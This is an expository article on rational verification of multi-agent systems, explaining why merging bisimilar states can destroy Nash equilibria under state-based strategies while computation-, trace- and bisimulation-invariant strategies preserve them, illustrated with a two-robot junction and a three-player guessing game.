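# Bisimulation, Nash equilibrium and the soundness of safety certificates on reduced models of multi-agent AI systems

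## What does it mean to certify a multi-agent system by its equilibria on a smaller model?

Formal verification means proving, rather than testing, that a system behaves as its designer intends. Its most successful method is model checking. An engineer describes the system as a finite graph of states and writes the desired property as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". A program then checks whether every path through the graph satisfies the formula. This works well when one designer decides what every component should do, but less well for multi-agent systems, in which each program pursues its own owner's goal and those goals may conflict. The graph of such a system will contain paths that nobody should expect to see, because they require some agent to act against its own interest.

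Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, proposed treating a multi-agent system as a game and checking only what happens when the agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Their example is the auction site eBay, where bidders wait until just before the deadline to bid. The bidders' preferences explain this habit, which cannot be inferred from a model of the bids that the site permits.

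The opposite simplification is to treat everyone outside the designer's control as an enemy. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, accepts this for a hospital lift, which should reach every requested floor even if a mischievous child keeps pressing one button. But it gives a silly answer for a self-driving car, because if all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best plan is to keep the car locked in a garage. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, add the practical argument that a step-by-step model of a human or a complex robot may be impossible to write, while its high-level objectives may be easier to identify.

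Games that describe real systems tend to be very large, so engineers would like to shrink them before checking them. A result for the smaller game is useful only if it also holds for the original.

### Two robots at a junction

Two delivery robots, A and B, arrive from different sides at a junction with room for only one of them. At each step, both robots choose simultaneously whether to go or wait. A robot that goes alone gets across and stays across. If both go from the start, they collide and neither ever moves again. The software also records which robot crossed first, so there are two final states in which both robots have crossed, one for each order.

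| State | Labels | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | both wait: start; only A goes: A-over; only B goes: B-over; both go: wreck |
| A-over | a | B goes: done-A; B waits: A-over |
| B-over | b | A goes: done-B; A waits: B-over |
| done-A | a, b | done-A, whatever the robots do |
| done-B | a, b | done-B, whatever the robots do |
| wreck | crash | wreck, whatever the robots do |

The label a means that robot A has crossed, and b that robot B has.

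The table describes a concurrent game structure. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) defines such a structure as a set of players, a set of propositions that serve as labels, a set of actions, a set of states, one initial state, and two functions. The labelling function λ gives each state the propositions that are true there. The transition function δ takes a state s and one available action per player, and returns the next state δ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), with no element of chance.

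A strategy is a function from histories to actions. A history is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ that the game has passed through so far, and player i's strategy fᵢ returns the player's next action, fᵢ(s₀, …, sₖ). Computer scientists usually define histories this way, though other definitions use past joint actions or past labels instead of states. Together, the players' strategies determine the whole infinite play.

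Each player also has a goal γᵢ, which is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), the language that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for stating properties of running programs. This example needs only two of its operators. The formula F p means that p holds now or at some later point ("eventually p"), and G p means that p holds now and at every later point ("always p"). Robot A's goal is F a and robot B's is F b. They have no other preferences, so A is indifferent between crossing first or last, early or late. The designer requires G ¬crash ("there is never a crash"), which is neither robot's goal.

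A choice of strategies f = (f₁, …, fₙ) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy gᵢ,

play(f₋ᵢ, gᵢ) ⊨ γᵢ implies play(f) ⊨ γᵢ.

Here f₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of every player except i, and ⊨ means "satisfies". This means that if a player could reach their goal by changing only their own strategy, they already reach it. Only a player whose goal is not met can have a reason to deviate.

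Suppose that A goes at once, and that B waits until A has crossed and then goes. Both cross, so neither can gain by deviating, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. Strategies that lead to a collision are never an equilibrium, because A would have done better to wait at the step where both robots go, let B cross alone, and follow one step later. It is also not an equilibrium for both robots to wait forever, since either could cross while the other waits. Every equilibrium of this game therefore satisfies G ¬crash. An ordinary model checker would reject the same formula on the same graph, because the graph contains a path on which both robots go at the same step. The results differ only because the equilibrium check assumes that the robots pursue their goals competently, so its verdict is only as reliable as that assumption.

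### Three questions about equilibria

Write NE(G) for the set of Nash equilibria of a game G, and φ for the property of interest. Rational verification asks three main questions:

- **Non-Emptiness:** does the game have any equilibrium, that is, is NE(G) ≠ ∅?
- **E-Nash:** does play(f) ⊨ φ hold for some f in NE(G)?
- **A-Nash:** does play(f) ⊨ φ hold for all f in NE(G)?

An existential certificate is the claim that some equilibrium satisfies φ, and a universal certificate is the claim that every equilibrium does. One algorithm can check both, because every equilibrium satisfies φ exactly when none satisfies ¬φ. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) uses this duality in its checking procedure. When a universal certificate fails, the procedure returns an equilibrium that violates φ, which the engineer can inspect.

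After a small change to the junction, the existential certificate can hold while the universal one fails. Suppose a collision only scratches the robots, so that both still get across, and the resulting state is labelled a, b and crash. Both robots now reach their goals even if they collide, and those goals don't include avoiding scratches, so "both go at once" is an equilibrium. The existential certificate for G ¬crash still holds because "A first, then B" remains an equilibrium, but the universal certificate fails because "both go at once" leads to a crash.

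A designer who can tell the agents what to do needs an existential certificate. *Rational synthesis* is the task of building a system together with such instructions. As *Rational Synthesis* (2009) introduced it, the output is a system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The strategies form an equilibrium, so no agent has an incentive to ignore its own. In a warehouse example from Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, two robots on a four-by-four grid must each reach the opposite corner, and each must move at every step. With one arrangement of obstacles, no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a crash, because one of them has nowhere to shuttle back and forth while the other passes. With a different arrangement, both robots have room to do this, and a safe equilibrium exists. A warehouse operator who installs both robots' software could install the strategies from that equilibrium.

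Few multi-agent systems have an operator with that much control, so a safety claim is normally universal, meaning that it covers every equilibrium. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) points out that a guarantee based on a suggested equilibrium lasts only as long as the agents agree to follow it, and they may settle on another equilibrium that violates the specification. Agents with different owners have no duty to choose the equilibrium the designer prefers. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) likewise distinguishes a cooperative version of the task, which asks for one good equilibrium, from a non-cooperative version, in which the system's strategy must secure the required payoff in every equilibrium that contains it. In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023), the principal seeking assurance observes only some of the agents'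 choices. In a two-player example from that paper, the answer for the same observation is yes to the existential question but no to the universal one, so a principal who asked only the existential question would be falsely reassured.

A designer often controls only one component and wants to know how it will perform alongside the others. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard fix that component's strategy and ask whether every rational response by the other players satisfies the specification. They then build the component's memory into the game graph, so that its moves become part of the rules, and ask whether every equilibrium of the enlarged game satisfies the specification.

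If a game has no equilibrium, a universal certificate is vacuous. Every property holds in all of the game's equilibria because there are none, so A-Nash returns yes for both "never crash" and "always crash". Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos" and gives an example of a game with no subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion that requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. One player in the game always receives a payoff of 0, yet the claim that this player gets more than 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium passes the check. Wooldridge and colleagues describe a system without equilibria as "inherently unstable", since whatever the agents do, at least one of them would rather have done something else. A universal certificate therefore also needs a yes to Non-Emptiness, which confirms that the game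 has an equilibrium, before it can support a claim that the system is safe.

### The cost of checking

For goals in LTL, all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete. The running time may grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the input, and "complete" means that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Raising n from 5 to 6 takes this figure from about four billion to about eighteen billion billion. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that the result holds even when the input lists every state of the system explicitly, so the complexity isn't caused by a compact description language. Ordinary model checking takes far less time. Checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the graph times 2 to the power of the formula's length. For CTL, another common temporal logic, the time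 is proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the formula.

The 2020 checking procedure first turns each player's goal into an automaton, a machine that checks whether a play satisfies the goal, and combines all the automata with the game. This step makes the procedure doubly exponential, because an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula that expresses the goal. The procedure then goes through every set of possible winners. For each player outside the set, it computes the punishing states, from which the other players together can prevent that player from ever achieving its goal. Finally, it looks for a play in which all the winners achieve their goals and any deviation by a loser leads immediately to a punishing state for that loser. If strategies can depend on the other players' past actions, such a play exists exactly when the game has an equilibrium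 with those winners.

E-Nash is easier to solve when the players' goals are simpler. Gutierrez and colleagues' complexity paper considers goals of the form "if these conditions recur for ever, then so do those", a fragment of LTL called GR(1). With these goals, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete for an LTL property, the same complexity as ordinary LTL model checking. If the property is also in GR(1), E-Nash can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. When each player instead maximises a long-run average payoff, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties.

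None of this reduces the number of states. Ten robots on a floor of a hundred squares have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint positions, even without modelling their batteries or parcels. For fixed goals, the worst-case bound on the 2020 procedure is polynomial in the number of states, but the polynomial's degree grows exponentially with the length of the goals. Halving the number of states therefore cuts the bound by much more than half, which makes a smaller game more attractive here than in ordinary model checking.

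### Merging states that behave alike

The standard way to shrink a model without changing its behaviour is to merge bisimilar states. A bisimulation is a relation R between states such that, whenever s R t:

- s and t have the same labels;
- if a joint action d leads from s to s′, then d leads from t to some t′ with s′ R t′;
- if a joint action d leads from t to t′, then d leads from s to some s′ with s′ R t′.

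Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and two systems are bisimilar if their initial states are. The quotient of a system is the reduced model made by merging all its bisimilar states. At the junction, done-A and done-B are bisimilar because they have the same labels and every joint action leads from each of them back to itself. No other pair of states shares its labels, so the quotient has five states instead of six, and it no longer records who crossed first.

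For ordinary model checking, merging bisimilar states is safe. Suppose the original and reduced systems start in bisimilar states and receive the same sequence of joint actions. Whenever their current states are bisimilar, the same joint actions are available in both, and each action leads to states that are again bisimilar. The two systems therefore show the same labels at every step. Since an LTL formula depends only on the sequence of labels, it holds on every path of one system exactly when it holds on every path of the other. *Structural Analysis of Boolean Equation Systems* (2010) recalls a result that extends beyond LTL, namely that two states of a transition system are bisimilar precisely when they satisfy the same formulas of the μ-calculus, a very expressive temporal logic.

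Tool builders rely on this. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes Storm, a tool for probabilistic systems, which can compute the quotient before the analysis starts. The quotient is often small enough to write out state by state. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) states that, for such systems, any LTL formula holds with the same probability in the quotient as in the original. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) uses a coarser relation that ignores how many steps pass without any visible change. This allows smaller quotients but does not preserve formulas that mention "the next step". Binary decision diagrams, a common way of storing large models, also do some merging automatically because they keep only one copy of identical subgraphs.

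*Structural Analysis of Boolean Equation Systems* calls the reductions from exact merging "often disappointing", and *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* finds exact bisimilarity too strong a requirement for many realistic models. Exact bisimilarity is still the natural place to start with games, because if a reduction that preserves every temporal formula were unsafe there, a rougher one would hardly be more trustworthy.

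The real system is the larger game, about which someone wants a guarantee, and the reduced model is the smaller game on which the check is done. A certificate on the reduced model is sound if its truth there guarantees its truth in the real system. The proof above establishes soundness directly for ordinary temporal properties. It is not enough for certificates about equilibria, because it shows only that the two systems have the same plays when compared by their labels. Whether a play is an equilibrium play also depends on what would have happened if one player had acted differently and how the others would have responded. Those responses are given by strategies, which are usually defined to take states as input, so merging states leaves fewer distinct histories on which a response can depend.

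At the junction this does no harm, because both robots have met their goals by the time they reach the merged state. In a larger system, the agents may still be reacting to one another when they reach a merged state. A universal certificate would then be unsound if the real system had a bad equilibrium with no counterpart in the quotient, and an existential certificate would be unsound if the quotient had a good equilibrium with no counterpart in the real system. The use of quotients in rational verification therefore depends on whether bisimilar games have the same Nash equilibria, a question that does not arise in ordinary model checking.

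## Do bisimilar games have the same Nash equilibria?

Bisimilar games do not, in general, have the same Nash equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues showed this in 2017, in the first published version of *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*. They gave a three-player game that has a Nash equilibrium and showed that merging two of its states produces a bisimilar game that has none.

The proof concerns run-based strategies, in which the next action depends on the past states, as it did for the robots at the junction. Comparing the equilibria of two games is awkward with such strategies because the games have different states, so a strategy for one is not a strategy for the other. One could match each game's strategies with the other's, but the matching would be somewhat arbitrary, and a sceptic could blame it for any mismatch between the equilibria. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore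 ask only whether an equilibrium exists, which they can answer for each game without matching strategies.

### A game with an equilibrium

Players 1 and 2 each choose between actions a and b, while player 3 chooses among a, b, a′ and b′. Player 1's goal is F p ("eventually p"), player 2's is F q, and player 3's is G ¬(p ∨ q), so player 3 succeeds exactly when both of the others fail.

The game has six states. The label p holds only at s₂, and q only at s₃. The other states, s₀, s₁, s₁′ and s₄, have no labels. Play starts at s₀, and once it reaches s₂, s₃ or s₄ it stays there, so at most two steps matter. The first step goes as follows, with the merged game shown alongside.

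| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Next state, larger game | Next state, merged game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | any | s₄ | s₄ |
| b | b | any | s₄ | s₄ |
| b | a | a or a′ | s₁ | s₁ |
| b | a | b or b′ | s₁′ | s₁ |
| a | b | a or a′ | s₁′ | s₁ |
| a | b | b or b′ | s₁ | s₁ |

If players 1 and 2 choose the same action, the game ends and player 3 wins. If they choose different actions, there is a second step, which works the same way at s₁ and s₁′.

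| Player 3 | Next state |
|---|---|
| a | s₄ if player 1 plays a; s₂ if player 1 plays b |
| b | s₄ if player 1 plays b; s₂ if player 1 plays a |
| a′ | s₄ if player 2 plays a; s₃ if player 2 plays b |
| b′ | s₄ if player 2 plays b; s₃ if player 2 plays a |

The second step is a guessing game. Player 3 plays a or b to guess player 1's action, and a′ or b′ to guess player 2's. A correct guess leads to s₄, where player 3 wins. After a wrong guess, the player whose action player 3 tried to guess wins. The remaining player has no influence on this step and cannot win. Player 3 can therefore be sure of stopping either player 1 or player 2 from winning, by trying to guess the other's action, but it has no sure way to stop both.

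Consider these strategies. At the start, all three players choose a. If the next state is s₁, player 3 plays a′. If it is s₁′, player 3 plays b. Players 1 and 2 can play anything at the second step.

The play that results is s₀, s₄, s₄, … and player 3 wins. Players 1 and 2 both lose, so the strategies form an equilibrium only if neither of them can win by deviating alone:

- Player 1 can change the play only by choosing b at the start. The joint action is then (b, a, a), which leads to s₁. Player 3 answers with a′, and the game moves to s₃ or s₄, depending on player 2. Neither state has the label p.
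- Player 2 can change the play only by choosing b at the start. The joint action is then (a, b, a), which leads to s₁′. Player 3 answers with b, and the game moves to s₂ or s₄, depending on player 1. Neither state has the label q.

Neither player gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It depends on player 3 being able to work out who deviated. Player 3 sees only the states, not the other players' actions. But it knows what everyone, itself included, was supposed to do, so it can infer from s₁ that player 1 deviated and from s₁′ that player 2 did. It can then use the punishment that works against that player.

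### The same game with two states merged

The states s₁ and s₁′ are bisimilar because they have the same labels (none) and each joint action leads from both of them to the same state. No other two states are bisimilar, because s₂ and s₃ have labels of their own, nothing can happen at s₄, and the joint action (a, a, b) leads from s₁ to s₂ but from s₀ to s₄. The quotient therefore has five states and is the merged game in the first table. Merging s₁ with s₁′ is about as conservative as a reduction can be. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a tool that stores the larger game as a binary decision diagram would probably merge them before any analysis began.

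The merged game has no Nash equilibrium in run-based strategies. Any three strategies produce a play that ends in s₂, s₃ or s₄, so exactly one player wins and the other two lose. In each case at least one of the losers could have won by deviating.

**The play ends in s₂ or s₃.** Player 3 has lost. The play must have passed through s₁, where player 1's strategy prescribes either a or b. Player 3 could have reached s₄ by choosing the same letter there. Player 3 need not have known player 1's choice in advance, because a deviation only has to succeed against the other players' fixed strategies.

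**The play passes through s₁ and ends in s₄.** Player 3 correctly guessed the action of player 1 or player 2, and that player could have won by playing the other letter at s₁.

**The play goes straight from s₀ to s₄.** Players 1 and 2 chose the same action at the start, and both lost. Player 3's strategy still prescribes an action for the history s₀, s₁, although that history never occurs. If that action is a or b, player 1 can switch its first action, which takes the game to s₁, and there choose the letter that player 3 does not. The game then moves to s₂, and player 1 wins. If the prescribed action is a′ or b′, player 2 can win in the same way, and the game moves to s₃.

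These cases cover every play, so no choice of strategies is an equilibrium. The equilibrium of the larger game fails in the last case. In the larger game, player 3 answered s₁ with a′ and s₁′ with b, but in the merged game it must choose one answer. If it keeps a′, player 2 can play b twice and reach q. If it keeps b, player 1 can play b and then a and reach p.

All of this concerns deterministic strategies, not randomised ones, which need separate treatment later. The result does not depend on how finely the goals distinguish between plays. In this game, the same argument works whether each goal is described as a set of state sequences or as a set of sequences of joint actions.

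### What the merging removed

Because the two games are bisimilar, an outside observer who watched every move and every label forever could not tell which game was running.

The smaller game loses the evidence of who deviated. In the larger game, the difference between s₁ and s₁′ has no effect on what can happen next. It matters only because player 3 can remember it and act on it. Bisimilarity compares what players can do from each state and ignores what the state reveals about past play.

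Real software has many such records. Suppose three companies' agents share a trading platform that has a field for the name of the last agent to break a rule. If the platform's own behaviour never depends on that field, a minimiser will remove it. But the agents may behave well only because each would react to the name in it.

The same problem can arise even when nobody is trying to shrink a model. Engineers often check a system one component at a time and rely on being able to replace a component with a bisimilar one later. Gutierrez and colleagues note that such a replacement can change which temporal properties the whole system satisfies in equilibrium. A strategy written for the old component may not even be valid for the new one, because its inputs may include states that no longer exist.

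One could object that the example proves less than it seems to, either because bisimilarity is the wrong way to compare games or because Nash equilibrium is the wrong way to predict play.

### Would another equivalence do?

Bisimilarity comes from the study of single systems, and it treats a joint action as one indivisible event. It pays no attention to which player controls which part. In 1998 Rajeev Alur and colleagues introduced a relation made for games, alternating bisimulation, which compares what groups of players can bring about. Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity*, restate the definition. Fix a group of players A. A relation R between states is an alternating bisimulation for A if, whenever s R t:

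- s and t have the same labels;
- for every choice of actions by A at s, there is a choice by A at t such that, for every reply by the other players at t, the other players have a reply at s that leads to related states;
- the same holds with s and t exchanged.

The larger game and the merged game pass this test for every group A. For any action A takes in one game, A can take the same action in the other. For any reply the remaining players then make in the second game, they can make the same reply in the first. The joint actions are then identical, so they lead to bisimilar states. The two games are therefore alternating bisimilar, but only one of them has an equilibrium.

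The same argument works for any bisimulation that matches joint actions by name, so bisimilar games are always alternating bisimilar. The converse is false. For example, if a single player reaches p by pressing a in one game and by pressing b in another, the player has the same power in both. The games are therefore alternating bisimilar, but they are not bisimilar in the sense used here. Gutierrez and colleagues state the inclusion in reverse, with every alternating bisimulation being a bisimulation. Their conclusion still holds, because it depends only on the copying argument.

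Alternating bisimulation is thus the more permissive relation, which makes it a poor candidate for a repair, because this pair of games is still equivalent under it. The pair is also equivalent under trace equivalence, which is even more permissive and only requires two systems to produce the same sequences of visible events. An equivalence that preserved run-based equilibria would have to be stricter than bisimilarity and distinguish s₁ from s₁′. Gutierrez and colleagues say that the right equivalence for games is open to debate.

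### Is Nash equilibrium the wrong concept?

The equilibrium of the larger game relies on a kind of threat that many game theorists dislike. Player 3 threatens to answer player 1's deviation with a′, but carrying out the threat could make player 3 miss its goal, since player 2 might then play b and make q true. Nash equilibrium does not require threats to be sensible to carry out. Perhaps a stricter equilibrium concept would rule this equilibrium out, and the two games would then have the same equilibria.

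Gutierrez and colleagues report that their negative results also hold for two stricter concepts, strong equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they give no separate proof. Their own example proves the claim for strong equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can deviate together so that every member gains. In the larger game, only players 1 and 2 have anything to gain. Neither can win by deviating alone, and they cannot both win because no play reaches both p and q, so the equilibrium is strong. The merged game has no Nash equilibrium and therefore no strong equilibrium.

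The example does not settle the question for subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such an equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including s₀, s₁. The guessing game at s₁ has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, because one player can always gain by changing letters. The larger game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither does the merged one, so the two games agree on this concept.

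A variation on the example does separate them. Keep the six states, the labels and the goals, but change the moves:

- At the start, each player chooses 0 or 1. If the sum is even, the game moves to s₄. If the sum is odd, it moves to s₁ when player 1 is the only one who chose 1, and to s₁′ otherwise.
- At s₁ and at s₁′, player 3 alone decides whether the game moves to s₂ or to s₃.

Let everyone choose 0, and let player 3 plan to move from s₁ to s₃ and from s₁′ to s₂. The game goes to s₄. If player 1 deviates, q becomes true, and if player 2 deviates, p becomes true, so neither gains. Once the game reaches s₁ or s₁′, player 3 loses whatever it does, so it has no reason to abandon its plan. The threats are therefore credible this time, and the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

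The states s₁ and s₁′ are again bisimilar, so we can merge them. If a play of the merged game passes through s₁, player 3 loses but could have won by choosing the other number at the start, which makes the sum even. If a play goes straight to s₄, players 1 and 2 both lose, and either could have taken the game to s₁ by choosing the other number. Player 3's strategy has a single response at s₁, and that response makes one of them win, so that player would have gained by switching. The merged game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect or otherwise.

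So the failure does not come from Nash equilibrium's tolerance of empty threats. It seems likely to affect any solution concept in which players enforce an arrangement by reacting to deviations, since the right reaction can depend on who deviated.

### Why some strategic formulas survive merging

Merging bisimilar states is still safe for some questions about strategies. The full version of alternating-time temporal logic, ATL\*, extends LTL with an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for each group of players A. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other players do. Merging bisimilar states never changes whether an ATL\* formula is true, even when the strategies are run-based.

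The games above illustrate this. The formulas ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ G ¬p and ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ G ¬q are true in both games, because player 3 can always guess at player 2's action to avoid p, or at player 1's to avoid q. The formula ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ G ¬(p ∨ q) is false in both, because players 1 and 2 can choose different actions at the start and then exploit whatever guess player 3's strategy prescribes.

To see why this holds in general, suppose that the players in A have winning strategies in the larger game, and that they find themselves in the merged one, where they can distinguish fewer histories. They can win by keeping an imaginary play of the larger game in mind:

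1. They look up what their old strategies prescribe after the imaginary history, and take those actions in the merged game.
2. They see which state the merged game moves to. Several combinations of actions by the other players might explain the move, and they pick any one of them.
3. They extend the imaginary play by the joint action they have just settled on, and go back to the first step.

The real and imaginary states stay bisimilar throughout, so their labels always match. The imaginary play follows the old winning strategies, so it satisfies ψ, and therefore the real play does too. The guess in the second step may be wrong about what the other players did, but the old strategies win whatever those players do. The same method works in the opposite direction, and formulas with nested operators follow by induction.

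ATL\* can express that player 3 has a strategy against player 1 and that it has a strategy against player 2, but an equilibrium requires a single strategy that stops whichever of them deviated. In the merged game, player 3 must guess at s₁ whether player 1 or player 2 deviated. If it only had to stop player 1, either guess would work. But an equilibrium strategy must stop the player who actually deviated, so a wrong guess lets that player win.

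Strategy Logic can express this, because it treats strategies as objects that a formula can name and reuse. In the notation of Gutierrez and colleagues, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x" and (i, x) means "player i uses x". One way to write that a three-player game has a Nash equilibrium is

⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩ ⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩ ⟨⟨x₃⟩⟩ (1, x₁) (2, x₂) (3, x₃) ⋀ᵢ ( ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ (i, y) γᵢ → γᵢ ).

The part in the large brackets is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, where y is the strategy player i might switch to. The usual semantics of Strategy Logic assumes run-based strategies, and with these the formula is true in the larger game and false in the merged one. Strategy Logic can therefore distinguish bisimilar games, which ATL\* cannot do, so no ATL\* formula is true in exactly the games that have a run-based equilibrium.

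Where ATL\* is expressive enough, the reduction can be very useful. In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) apply it to ThreeBallot, a voting system that works without cryptography, to check whether a coerced voter always has a strategy for voting as intended while seeming to obey the coercer. ATL\* suits this question because it concerns what one party can achieve whatever another does. With reduced models, they could check elections with five voters and two candidates, or three voters and four candidates, whereas an earlier analysis by a different method had covered at most three voters and two candidates. Because the voters see only part of the state, the reduction needs a specially designed bisimulation. The first version, in their earlier conference paper, was too weak to preserve even the simpler logic ATL.

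ATL\* needs only a small change to express equilibria. In ATL\*, each new operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ discards the strategies that earlier operators introduced. A variant called ATL\* with strategy contexts keeps them in force, so one player can change strategy while the others keep theirs. Belardinelli, Dima and Murano (2018), in *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies*, prove that this variant is exactly as expressive as a fragment of Strategy Logic, and that the fragment can describe Nash equilibria. They also define a bisimulation that preserves all formulas of the fragment. Since these formulas can express the existence of an equilibrium, the two three-player games cannot be bisimilar in this sense.

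The stricter relations that a repair would need do exist, but they allow less merging. The one for this fragment is stricter than necessary, because two games can satisfy all the same formulas without being related by it, so it rules out some harmless merges. For the whole of Strategy Logic, Belardinelli, Dima and Murano cite an earlier result that relies on a much stronger relation, local isomorphism. The alternative is to keep bisimilarity but have strategies depend on past joint actions, or on past labels, instead of on past states. Bisimilar games then satisfy the same formulas of Strategy Logic, including the formula for the existence of an equilibrium.

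## Which kinds of strategy make equilibria survive the reduction?

Merging s₁ with s₁′ destroyed the equilibrium of the three-player game because player 3's strategy took states as its input, and the merged game has one fewer state. Gutierrez and colleagues keep bisimilarity but change what strategies take as input. They study three alternatives to the usual strategies based on past states, and prove that bisimilar games have matching equilibria with each.

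### What a player can notice

A play can be described at three levels of detail. Its computation is the sequence of joint actions d₀, d₁, d₂, …, its run is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and its trace is the sequence of labels λ(s₀), λ(s₁), λ(s₂), …. In a deterministic game, the computation determines the run, and the run determines the trace. The reverse is not true, since different joint actions can lead to the same state and different states can have the same labels.

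The four kinds of strategy differ in which record they use:

- A **computation-based** strategy chooses the next action from the past joint actions.
- A **run-based** strategy chooses it from the past states, as all the strategies have done so far.
- A **trace-based** strategy chooses it from the past labels.
- A **bisimulation-invariant** strategy is a run-based strategy that picks the same action after any two histories whose states are bisimilar step by step.

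Suppose that in the first step of the three-player game, player 1 chooses b and the other two choose a, so the larger game moves from s₀ to s₁. There were 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible joint actions at that step. The table shows how many of them player 3's strategy must respond to in the same way at the second step.

| Kind of strategy | Player 3's evidence in the larger game | Joint actions treated alike, larger game | Joint actions treated alike, merged game |
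|---|---|---|---|
| computation-based | (b, a, a) | 1 | 1 |
| run-based | s₀, s₁ | 4 | 8 |
| bisimulation-invariant | s₀, then s₁ or s₁′ | 8 | 8 |
| trace-based | no labels, twice | 16 | 16 |

The four joint actions in the run-based row are (b, a, a), (b, a, a′), (a, b, b) and (a, b, b′). Player 3 knows that it played a, which leaves only (b, a, a) and identifies player 1 as the deviator. A bisimulation-invariant strategy treats all eight cases in which players 1 and 2 chose different actions the same. A trace-based strategy cannot even react to the end of the game, because s₄ has no labels either.

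Only the run-based row changes when the two states merge.

### Why the other three kinds survive

Two bisimilar systems pass through bisimilar states when they receive the same joint actions, so they have the same computations and the same traces. They may not have the same runs, because they may have no states in common.

A computation-based strategy is a function on finite computations. Bisimilar games share these, and bisimilar states offer the same actions, so a strategy for one game is already a strategy for the other. The proof that the equilibria coincide then takes three steps:

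1. Any choice of strategies f produces the same computation in both games. At the start nobody has seen anything, so the players act identically. If the joint actions agree up to step k, the strategies receive the same input and agree at step k + 1 as well.
2. The players judge the result in the same way. The theorem treats player i's goal as a set Γᵢ of computations, and this set is the same in both games. An LTL goal defines such a set, because a computation has the same trace in both.
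3. If player i gains by switching from fᵢ to gᵢ in one game, the same switch therefore gives the same gain in the other.

So f is a Nash equilibrium of one game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the other. This result is much stronger than agreement on whether an equilibrium exists, because the two games also have the same equilibrium computations and equilibrium traces. The proof for trace-based strategies is the same, except that the first step also uses that equal computations have equal traces.

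A bisimulation-invariant strategy f for a game M still takes M's states as input, so we need to translate it for use in a bisimilar game M′. After a history π of M′, the translated strategy plays f(π′), where π′ is any history of M that is bisimilar to π step by step. Such a history always exists, because the joint actions that produced π in M′ lead through bisimilar states in M. f gives the same action whichever π′ we choose, because all the candidates are bisimilar to π and hence to each other.

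Unrestricted run-based strategies cannot always be translated from the larger game to the merged one. The history s₀, s₁ in the merged game corresponds to two histories in the larger game, s₀, s₁ and s₀, s₁′. Player 3's strategy gives a′ after one and b after the other, so it doesn't determine a single action for the merged history. With the restriction, the translation matches the strategies of the two games one to one. Translated strategies produce the same computation as the originals, so profitable deviations in one game correspond to profitable deviations in the other.

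All three proofs rewrite the strategy as a computation-based strategy that must make the same choice after both computations in certain pairs. For a trace-based strategy, these are the pairs with the same trace, and for a bisimulation-invariant strategy, they are the pairs that lead through bisimilar states. The proofs work because these pairs are the same in bisimilar games. The argument fails for run-based strategies, which must make the same choice after computations that lead through the same states, because merging states creates more such pairs. The argument also covers players who observe different things, for example when each player sees the labels and its own past actions, as long as the computations that look alike to each player are the same in bisimilar games.

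The reduction must also preserve the goals. A goal that depends on the names of states, rather than on labels or actions, can lose its meaning when states merge. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which the goal "both players choose a at the first step" corresponds to a set of runs in one game but not in a bisimilar one, where (a, a) and (a, b) lead to the same state.

### What extra observation is worth

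The preservation theorems compare two games under one kind of strategy. Another comparison holds the game fixed and varies the kind of strategy. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that in deterministic games, an equilibrium among players who observe only states remains an equilibrium if a player can also see everyone's actions, even though a better-informed player has more ways to deviate.

Suppose the other players use run-based strategies f₋ᵢ, and player i has a profitable deviation gᵢ that depends on past joint actions. Because the game is deterministic and the other strategies are fixed, gᵢ leads to a single computation d₀, d₁, …, through states s₀, s₁, …, which player i can work out in advance. Let hᵢ be the strategy that takes player i's part of dₖ after the history s₀, …, sₖ, for every k, and follows fᵢ after any other history. Then hᵢ depends only on states and produces the same computation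 against f₋ᵢ as gᵢ does, so it is an equally profitable deviation.

The construction relies on memory. If the plan requires different actions on two visits to the same state, hᵢ can prescribe both because the history is longer at the second visit. A strategy that depends only on the current state cannot always follow the plan.

Extra observation is valuable to the players who have to react to a deviation, because they didn't plan it. It makes more threats possible without creating new profitable deviations, so it can only add equilibria. Once every strategy has been rewritten as a computation-based one, the sets of equilibria of a deterministic game are nested:

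NE(trace-based) ⊆ NE(bisimulation-invariant) ⊆ NE(run-based) ⊆ NE(computation-based).

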